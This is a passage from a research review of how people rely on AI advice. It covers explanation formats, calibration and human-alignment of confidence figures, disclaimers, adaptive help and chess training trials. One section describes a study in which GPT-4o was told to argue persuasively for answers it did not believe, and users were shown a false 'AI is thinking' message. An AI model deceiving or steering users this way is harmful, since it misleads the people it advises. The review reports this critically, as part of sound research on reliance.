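The paper attributes the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists judging better when to follow the AI. The comparison with the list fits this explanation. But radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong answers with the reasoning than with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept right answers, and the AI was also right on one more case. That extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

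The researchers checked for this in two ways. In a statistical model that allowed for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 96% with the list, 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone. This second check leaves out the cases where the format was most likely to matter, so it is inconclusive too. The results justify testing step-by-step reasoning again with identical diagnoses in every group.

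The result for the list is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. In three of the 20 cases, the right answer was on the list but not at the top. Yet when the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their answer at least 63% of the time. Five named options may look complete, so people stop thinking of others. That would explain why radiologists missed a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, but it would hardly explain why they chose the first entry over a better one further down. The groups also saw wrong answers on partly different cases, and radiologists might have made some of those mistakes without help.

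### People who would rather not see the reasons

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI predicting the risk of default. Some earned a bonus if the borrower repaid, and others received fixed pay. The experiments involved 2,512 people, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

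In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more willing than the others to see the scores and less willing to see the explanations. When the instructions drew attention to fairness, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants on neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained arbitrary details in place of race and gender.

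When explanations revealed that the AI had marked down women or non-white borrowers, people more often overrode its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Looking at an explanation could therefore lead them to give up profit, and Chan interprets their avoidance of explanations as wilful ignorance. A lender that relies on explanations to reveal discrimination should not expect staff on commission to open them voluntarily.

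Overriding an AI more often doesn't always improve decisions. In an experiment described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted facts relevant to the task, but their overrides were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, Chan found that people also undervalue explanations when they have no conflict of interest. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap was now probably wrong. Instead, they offered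 25.6% less. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers led them through the logic.

Explanations are most useful in cases like this example. The AI had data on the gap, the loan officer knew the reason for it, and the officer could not have connected the two without the explanation.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people may ignore explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. In their account, a person weighs the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of catching a mistake.

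Suppose a clerk's AI is wrong on one insurance claim in ten, and catching a mistake saves 30 minutes of work later. Checking a claim then saves three minutes on average, so if reading the whole file takes ten minutes, she will reasonably accept the AI's answer. An explanation that points to the decisive clause in the policy might cut the check to one minute and make it worthwhile, but she would still have no reason to check if the explanation itself took ten minutes to work through.

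Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow. A larger reward for right answers also reduced it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* applies the same idea to an earlier experiment in which explanations had failed to help. People could check an AI's answers about a passage by reading either the passage or the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either.

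The account has held up fairly well as a description of when people check, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Anyone can follow the route the AI draws and see whether it reaches the exit, so the explanation is enough to prove the answer. In Marusich's experiment, an explanation could include the true facts that a student rarely missed school and had never failed a class, and the student might still fail this one. Those facts are easy to check, but checking them does little to establish whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld had already argued that explanations help people outperform the AI only if people can use them to verify its answer. Many of the decisions that people most want help with, such as whether to approve a loan, depend on outcomes that no one can verify in advance.

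Better AI also weakens the incentive to check. If the clerk's AI is wrong on one claim in a hundred, a check is worth only 18 seconds of her time, so even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. That is fine for routine claims, where she loses little by accepting them all. When a rare mistake could kill a patient, checking is still worthwhile for the patient, but a tired doctor may not feel the difference in stakes.

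### Evidence for and against

A more radical proposal is to leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls for *evaluative AI*, which gives people evidence for and against each option they are considering and lets them reach their own conclusion. With no recommendation to accept or reject, people have to weigh the evidence, and the system doesn't argue for one side.

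Le and colleagues (2024) tested a version in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against each possible answer made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they also showed slightly more underreliance. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers have suggested the same remedy for screening, with one set of reasons for accepting a submission and another for rejecting it, but have not yet tested it.

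The radiologists' list of five diagnoses offered alternatives but ranked them, so it still contained a recommendation, and each justification gave only the reasons for its own diagnosis. A fair trial of Miller's idea would have to present the options in no particular order and include the findings that count against each one.

Even then, leaving out the recommendation deprives the person of a piece of evidence, sometimes the best available. In the X-ray example, Deniz gets 70 right alone and would get 80 by copying the AI every time. If he saw only the evidence for and against a fracture, he would have to get ten more X-rays right on his own just to do as well as copying the AI. Showing evidence without a recommendation therefore makes most sense when the person is about as good as the AI or knows something that it doesn't, as Chan's loan officers did.

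## Does showing the AI's confidence or track record calibrate trust?

A number takes less time to read than an explanation. The screen can show how confident the AI is in its current answer or how often it has been right in the past. Either figure should help a person decide when to rely on the AI, as long as the figure is accurate and the person knows how to use it.

### Combining two confidences

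For a yes/no question, an AI is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level b:

P(the answer is yes, given that the AI's confidence in yes is b) = b

Suppose a doctor has her own opinion, stated as a confidence h that the answer is yes. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, and she and the AI rely on independent evidence, she can combine the two confidences by multiplying odds:

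combined odds of yes = h/(1 − h) × b/(1 − b)

Suppose she is 60% sure of yes and the AI is 80% sure of no, so b, the AI's probability of yes, is 20%. Her odds are 1.5 and the AI's are 0.25, so the combined odds are 0.375, or a 27% chance of yes, and she should switch to no. But if she wrongly feels 90% sure, her odds are 9 and the combined odds are 2.25, or a 69% chance of yes, so she keeps an answer that is probably wrong. The AI's figure and her arithmetic are both correct, but she is overconfident in her own judgement, and calibrating the AI does not fix that.

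*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites an earlier finding that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated AI confidence than with calibrated confidence. Under the odds rule, one possible explanation is that exaggerated AI confidence can cancel out a person's own error, but only if the exaggeration is the right size. If the AI's confidence were inflated to 96% for no, the overconfident doctor would arrive at the correct 27%, but a colleague who was correctly 60% sure would end up too low, at 6%.

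### When a higher figure deserves less trust

The odds rule also assumes independent evidence, which is unlikely when a doctor and an AI use the same X-ray. Imagine 200 patients who may have pneumonia. The AI has only the X-rays and gives 100 patients a 40% chance and the other 100 a 60% chance. The doctor has also examined the patients.

| Patients with pneumonia | AI's figure is 40% | AI's figure is 60% |
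|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects pneumonia | 18 of 20 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Doctor doubts it | 22 of 80 (28%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the first hundred patients and 60 of the second are ill. The doctor's opinion is informative too, but when she suspects pneumonia and the AI's figure is high, her suspicion often comes from the same shadow that raised the figure. When she suspects it despite a low figure, she has usually heard something through her stethoscope.

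Suppose the treatment has serious side effects and is worth giving only if the chance of pneumonia is above 80%. The doctor should then treat the patients she suspects have pneumonia when the AI's figure is 40%, but not those she suspects have it when the figure is 60%. Hardly any doctor would do that, because a higher figure looks like a stronger reason to treat. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated but anyone who treats a higher figure as stronger evidence must fall short of the best possible decisions.

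Their remedy is *human-alignment*, a relation between the AI's confidence and the person's own. Take any two groups of cases. If both confidences in yes are at least as high in the second group as in the first, yes must be at least as common in the second group:

P(yes, given h and b) ≤ P(yes, given h′ and b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The table breaks this rule by 20 percentage points, the difference between 90% and 70%. If nothing breaks it, a person can make the best possible use of the two confidences while always treating higher figures as stronger evidence. If the violations are small, the loss is small too. (*Confidence alignment* is something else. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses that term for a person's self-confidence moving towards the AI's.)

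One way to achieve human-alignment is *multicalibration*, which comes from fairness research and means making the AI's figures accurate within each of several groups as well as on average. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. The doctor would first record whether she suspects pneumonia. If she does, the AI would show 90% or 70% instead of its original 40% or 60%, and if she doesn't, it would show 28% or 50%. Two patients with identical X-rays could therefore get different figures.

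This requires the developer to have enough past cases at every level of the doctor's confidence. The figure also now includes her opinion, so if she adjusts it for her own suspicions, she counts them twice, as the Danish family doctors did with their dipstick results.

### Does alignment improve decisions?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in existing data from 471 Americans on four tasks: naming the period of a painting, spotting sarcasm in online comments, identifying a city from a photograph, and judging from census details whether someone earned over $50,000. The scores below show how often a randomly chosen "yes" case received higher confidence than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 50%.

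| Task | Largest alignment violation | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1 point | 79.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Art | 6 points | 72.7% | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 22 points | 82.5% | 89.9% | 86.5% |
| Census | 30 points | 77.3% | 80.0% | 79.9% |

People with the AI beat the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, which fits the theory. The other results fit it less well. People with the AI finished just 0.1 points behind it on the census task, where alignment was worst, but 4.7 points behind on the well-aligned art task. The tasks also differed in how much better the AI was than the people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about the result because nobody had varied alignment within a task.

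*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* reports an experiment that varied alignment. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers made alignment worse for one group by biasing which cards participants saw. They tended to show fewer red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied, and more when it was less red.

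When their first guess was the less likely colour, people in the better-aligned groups ended on the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the badly aligned group. But alignment wasn't the only difference, because the groups also varied in how many rounds had misleading cards and which rounds those were. The researchers also calculated the best score people could have reached by always treating higher figures as stronger evidence. It barely differed between the groups, so the limit that the theory describes can't account for most of the gap.

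A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its cards were rigged like the badly aligned group's, but the researchers had corrected the AI's figures by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation fell from 20 points to 12, and people chose the likelier colour about 2 points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. This evidence suggests that correcting the figures probably helps, but only a little.

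Alignment might matter more over time, by making it easier to learn when to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares what a person has to learn with and without alignment. Suppose she has four levels of confidence and the AI can show twelve confidence figures. Without alignment, she may need to learn the right decision for each of the 48 combinations, but with perfect alignment she needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each of her levels of confidence, such as "when I'm doubtful, treat if the AI shows more than 70%".

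They measure *regret*, the total benefit lost while learning, compared with knowing the best rule from the start. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B possible AI figures, any learner can face a situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their method keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI figures. In tests on data from two earlier studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even where alignment was imperfect. But the learner was an algorithm that received the right answer after every decision. Without any such feedback, a doctor can't learn the cut-offs, even with perfect alignment.

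### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

A chatbot's written answer usually comes without a confidence figure. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with such answers. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

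One group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. Another saw the same text with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third group saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability, with strong red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group read only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
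|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: rejected helpful advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Jars: rejected helpful advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |

For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it. The figures leave out cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

On the LSAT questions, highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving out the answer. Underreliance seems to have risen in both groups, though those increases could be due to chance. On the jars, leaving out the answer clearly reduced overreliance but also clearly increased underreliance. Participants had to finish the calculation to learn the AI's estimate, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. None of the three methods significantly changed accuracy on either task.

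The disclaimer was the only method that made people significantly better at telling helpful from unhelpful advice, and only on the LSAT questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. The disclaimer may have prompted people to read more carefully, or the result may be a fluke, since Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for them and this one only just reached significance (p = 0.04). They also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, which a four-question experiment can't test.

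Highlighting varies with the answer, but it is easy to misread. A model may assign a low probability to a word because several synonyms would work equally well, and may assign a high probability to every word of a false statement. Participants learned that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

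People's own confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right to follow or reject the advice. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice.

### Giving people less information

If people misuse a precise figure, a cruder one might work better. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 US loan specialists who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. They approved or rejected real loan applications, and the researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time. Each specialist judged ten applications with no AI and ten with the AI's estimated chance of repayment. For the other thirty, they saw only whether the estimate was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

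| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The AI's full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The odds rule shows how less information can lead to a better decision. Suppose the AI gives a borrower a 58% chance of repaying, and the specialist's own reading of the application suggests 35%. If she multiplies the odds, she gets 43% and rejects the loan. But the AI has already used everything on the application, so she is counting the same evidence twice, and the correct figure is still 58%. If she sees only "above 50%", and borrowers in that group repay 80% of the time on average, multiplying the odds gives her 68% and she approves the loan. She still counts the evidence twice, but the error no longer changes her decision.

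The specialists gave their own reading too much weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong had told them how common repayment was and how the AI performed, so missing information is a less likely explanation here than in the experiments that Hullman and colleagues criticised. The gain over the full estimate was 4 points, or 3 after allowing for differences between applications. Decisions were also about three seconds faster.

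Copying the AI was the best strategy in this experiment and would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists had nothing to add, so the cruder yes/no signal helped by making them agree with the AI more often when it mattered. But a specialist who has met the borrower may need to know whether the AI's estimate was 51% or 99% before she overrules it, and a yes/no signal doesn't show that. When offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists picked the full estimate, 45 picked a yes/no signal and 35 wanted no AI at all.

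### Telling people how good the AI is

An AI's track record is simpler to report than its confidence in each answer. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling people that record. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and told half the participants how many it got right.

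| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in score, hidden | Change in score, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people weren't shown the AI's accuracy, they switched to its answer about equally often whichever AI they had, and they expected it to be right about 60% of the time. Seeing the actual figure therefore made them more cautious with the two weaker AIs but changed little with the best one, which was as accurate as they had assumed.

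The benefit with the worst AI is less certain than it appears in the table. The two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% without the figure and 25% with it. The informed group avoided a loss only relative to its own first guesses, which happened to be worse than the other group's.

People who knew the figure also didn't make full use of it. With three contestants, a random guess is right 33% of the time. If an AI is right only 20% of the time, its choice is evidence against that contestant, and nobody should switch to it. Informed participants still switched to it on 14% of the transcripts. With the best AI, copying every guess would have scored 60%, but participants who knew this scored 46%. Like the overconfident doctor, they overestimated themselves. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, which were right less than 40% of the time, so the AI seemed no better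 than they were.

### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

People who use one chatbot for many tasks rarely see an accuracy figure for each, so they form their own impression of how accurate it is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, studied how that impression carries over from one task to another. They asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

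For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If that relation holds across the whole range, a person who finishes one task believing the AI is 90% accurate will start the next with an estimate about 18 to 24 points higher than a person who finishes believing it is 30% accurate.

Biswas and colleagues' argument that a rational user would start afresh with each task seems too strict. A system that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, and participants could not have known that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. Some carry-over of trust is sensible, though risky when a system's abilities are as uneven as they were here.

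Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 50% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get five out of ten answers right. After it gets nine of the next ten right, her estimate should rise to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If she updated half as much, she would reach only 60%. This slow updating may be one reason so few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI was failing. Participants in Biswas's experiment also had unusually good feedback, because they saw the correct answer every time.

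Without such feedback, using an AI can raise confidence whether or not its advice is good. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one study, 200 participants could ask for a chatbot's plan, and in another the researchers decided at random which of 300 participants received one. Receiving the plan made people more confident in the AI and in themselves.

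The researchers removed one key step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice that the step was missing. In at least the first study, the instructions warned them that such systems make mistakes and suggested checking important information. No group went without the warning for comparison, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough to make people notice the missing step reliably.

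### Which figure would help most?

Confidence information seems most useful when it corrects a false belief that would lead to a wrong decision. Seeing the AI's accuracy made game-show participants more careful with an AI that was worse than they had assumed, but they remained overconfident in themselves and so didn't make full use of the best AI. A confidence figure for each case can help more than an overall track record because it shows where the AI is weak, but people have to know what it measures and how far it overlaps with what they already know. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people see.

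Even an accurate track record may not show readers how much to trust the AI when they disagree with it. In the earlier example of the hundred X-rays, the AI was right on 80, and a hospital might well display that figure. But in the 30 cases where Carla and Deniz disagreed with the AI, it was right only 20 times, or 67%. If a reader were as accurate as the AI, it would be right in only 50% of their disagreements, but the display would still show 80%. A hospital could calculate this rate for each reader if it recorded their first answers and later learned the correct diagnoses. This single number would correct a reader's view of both the AI and herself, though none of these experiments tested it.

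## Does adapting the help or training the person improve reliance?

An explanation that helps one person catch an AI's mistake may persuade another to repeat it. Fixed forcing steps slow everyone down, whether or not the AI is right. A hospital could instead vary the help by doctor and case, or keep the help the same and try to change how doctors use it through training, feedback or rewards.

### A program that chooses the help

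In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person, such as a set with pilates rather than one with running for someone who wants to become more flexible. A simulated AI recommended the wrong set on a little over a quarter of the questions.

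Before each question, the program looked at the *state*, which consisted of five facts:

- whether the participant enjoys effortful thinking, according to a short questionnaire
- which of four considerations decides the question (intensity, the invented person's goal, safety or a medical condition)
- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- how well the participant has done so far on questions about that consideration
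- how well the participant did on three questions without help at the start

Four considerations and two levels of each of the other variables make 64 states. The program then took one of four *actions*: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to ask for both.

The *reward* combined two goals:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the participant gets the current question right and 0 otherwise, and d is the same for a later, unassisted question on the same consideration. The reward depends only on accuracy on the current question when λ is 0, and only on learning when λ is 1.

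To collect data, the researchers had 142 people answer 24 questions each with largely random kinds of help. From these answers the program estimated Q(s, a), the reward it could expect from action a in state s, by applying this update many times:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(s, a))

The step size α sets how far each answer moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. When the goal was accuracy, γ was 0, so each estimate moved towards the share of right answers that people gave with that help in that state. The program then always chose the action with the highest estimate. It had 3,408 answers for 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 each, so many of the estimates must have been rough, which made it important to test the result on new people.

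The accuracy version mostly gave a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right and gave nothing when the AI was wrong. For people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, it sometimes offered the button instead. These people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it had much the same effect as giving nothing.

In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy version led to more right answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking got 75% right, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, people who don't enjoy it got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI. Each experiment found complementarity in only one of the two groups, and the group differed between experiments.

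Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version. The second experiment found no significant difference between the two versions, but such people learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations. They also overrelied more when given explanations alone. The explanations for wrong recommendations were true but irrelevant. For instance, running pushes people to their limit, but it doesn't make them flexible. Someone can think about such an explanation, learn a fact from it and still be misled, so overreliance doesn't always come from a lack of thought.

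### When the system can't tell that it is wrong

In these experiments, Buçinca and colleagues told the program whether the AI was actually right, although Harvard SEAS describes the program as taking account of how confident the AI is. The researchers acknowledge that giving it this information is unrealistic and say it made the results easier to interpret. A system that could always detect its own errors would hardly need a person, because with only two options it could recommend the other one and be right every time.

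Deniz's hundred X-rays illustrate roughly how much this matters. Suppose a filter hides some of the AI's advice, and Deniz keeps his own answer when the advice is hidden. The totals below include the 60 X-rays that he and the AI both get right.

| Advice Deniz sees | Right where only the AI was right | Right where only Deniz was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 81 |
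| Only the right advice | 16 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 86 |
| What remains after a filter hides 60% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice | 12.8 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 80.8 |

The last filter is three times as likely to hide wrong advice as right advice, yet Deniz is no better off with it than when he sees all the advice. He might even do worse, because if he learns that the system shows only high-confidence answers, he may accept the remaining wrong ones more readily.

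### Adjusting to a person's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) varied the help according to how much the person trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions with two possible answers, and doctors diagnosed written cases with four possible diagnoses. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again and then learned the correct answer. Finally, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

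That rating predicted what they did on the next question. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer after ratings below 5. After ratings above 8, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong.

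The reported gains of up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and up to 20% better accuracy are the best results from three settings: science questions with a calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident one, and the doctors' cases.

| Change compared with no added help | Supporting explanation at low trust | Opposing explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Underreliance down 13–31% | Overreliance down 10–23% |
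| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

All these figures cover only questions where the person and the AI disagreed and trust was low or high. The gains were generally smaller across all disagreements.

Another experiment used a real language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1, and both kinds of explanation. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy on disagreements rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, and total inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, a relative fall of 18%, about half the headline figure. The total adds the share of wrong advice people followed to the share of right advice they rejected, so someone who switched at random would score 100%. The fall therefore suggests that people became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more or less willing to follow the AI.

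The timing of explanations seems to have mattered. Doctors became less accurate when they saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that showing explanations every time exposes people to many misleading ones. They also found that a ten-second pause before the final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high.

The groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. When the researchers calculated results person by person, most groups had fewer than ten people who had made enough decisions at low or high trust to be included. The added help can also change later trust ratings, so the low-trust moments in two groups may come from different kinds of people. The result needs a larger trial that compares everyone's accuracy over all questions.

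### Can a system tell how much someone trusts it?

A workplace system would have to keep asking people how much they trust the AI or infer it from their behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust, such as using the AI's accuracy on the last five questions. None scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of low-trust or high-trust moments a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that scored 0.5 might miss half the moments when a doctor trusts the AI too much, and half its alarms might be false.

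Asking people to rate the AI is more reliable, and it had little effect on their decisions in a separate check. But a doctor with thirty patients may not want to rate the AI thirty times. She may also start giving it an 8 to avoid the ten-second pause that follows a 9.

Even a perfect measure of a person's trust would not show whether that trust is too high. A rating of 9 is too high for an AI that is right 71% of the time but reasonable for one that is right 97% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual performance, which would require a track record for the kind of case the person is judging.

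Adaptive help can also steer people. The researchers generated the supporting explanations by telling GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each answer, even if it didn't believe that answer was correct. A sceptical doctor therefore saw a persuasive case for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. This seems to have helped on balance, but a company that earns more when doctors accept its recommendations could use the same method without the opposing explanations.

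In another version, people with low trust saw a message saying the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, and any benefit would have come from deceiving them. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using their method to manipulate people and want systems to disclose that they track trust. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not their managers, should choose what the system optimises and which of their traits it records. An employer who learned which staff dislike effortful thinking could hold it against them.

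### An alert or an answer

A system can also flag a decision as important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only marked such moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

Recommended moves helped most when they appeared, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves. Alerts helped less at first but also improved the following moves. Both were better than no help. Expert players got over 70% as much benefit from alerts as from recommended moves, while novices gained less from alerts.

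Poulidis and colleagues think that being given the answer reduced players' effort and interrupted their thinking. The recommended moves may also have led to positions that the players couldn't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move is best only if the player can follow it up correctly. An engine might recommend giving up a rook for an attack that wins in six precise moves, but an amateur who can't find the other five would do better with a simpler move. A good adviser should therefore consider what the person is likely to do next.

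The chess AI was almost always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether alerts protect people from bad advice. An alert contains no answer to copy, but people may assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. The students in Skitka's experiment made much the same assumption when their aid failed to announce an event.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports a 12-week trial by three of the same chess researchers, who randomly assigned more than 200 chess-club students to one of two versions of a training app. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the app, both versions alerted students to important positions and, after they moved, showed them any better move they had missed. One version also had a button that revealed the best move before they moved.

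Students who could request the AI's help with a button played better during training, but their skill improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without the button. Students with the button asked for about five moves per game in the first week and eleven by the last, although they knew they were relying on the AI too much. They learned less because they asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their ability. This loss was no smaller among more skilled players, but it was smaller among highly motivated ones.

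Both groups could learn the best move in important positions, but students without the button had to try first. The trial therefore somewhat supports the idea that people keep or build skill by deciding before they see the AI's answer. The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, which may explain part of the gap. Since every student received alerts, the trial can't show whether alerts helped them learn.

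The result suggests that judging a new AI system by how well doctors perform while using it could mislead a hospital. If the doctors are still learning, the version that gives the best results now may leave them less able to notice the AI's mistakes later. However, the trial measured students' chess skill, not how they responded to wrong advice.

### Teaching people about AI

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI still did worse with flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. To find out whether a course works, researchers need to give it to a random half of the participants and then show everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice.

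*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared a control group with people who had completed a role-playing exercise about how language models learn. The trained group scored higher on a test of AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain in understanding data. The groups did not differ significantly on the two items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. A person can therefore know more about AI without being better prepared for a chatbot that argues well for the wrong answer.

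A course could also just make people more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong. To help Deniz, the course would have to teach him about this particular AI's errors, for example that it often mistakes an old fracture for a new one.

Practice with feedback might teach him that, but the evidence is discouraging. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned after every question whether the AI had been right, and their trust in it still led to mistakes. Feedback on every case also failed to correct the doctors in Vinas's experiments, and Biswas's participants were slow to learn from it. None of these experiments compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so feedback may have prevented worse mistakes. Participants also had to find the pattern in the AI's errors themselves. A trainer who already knows the pattern could choose practice cases that make it obvious.

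### Does it help to raise the stakes?

If people follow wrong advice because checking is too much trouble, paying them more for right answers should help. It did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but results on other tasks have been less encouraging.

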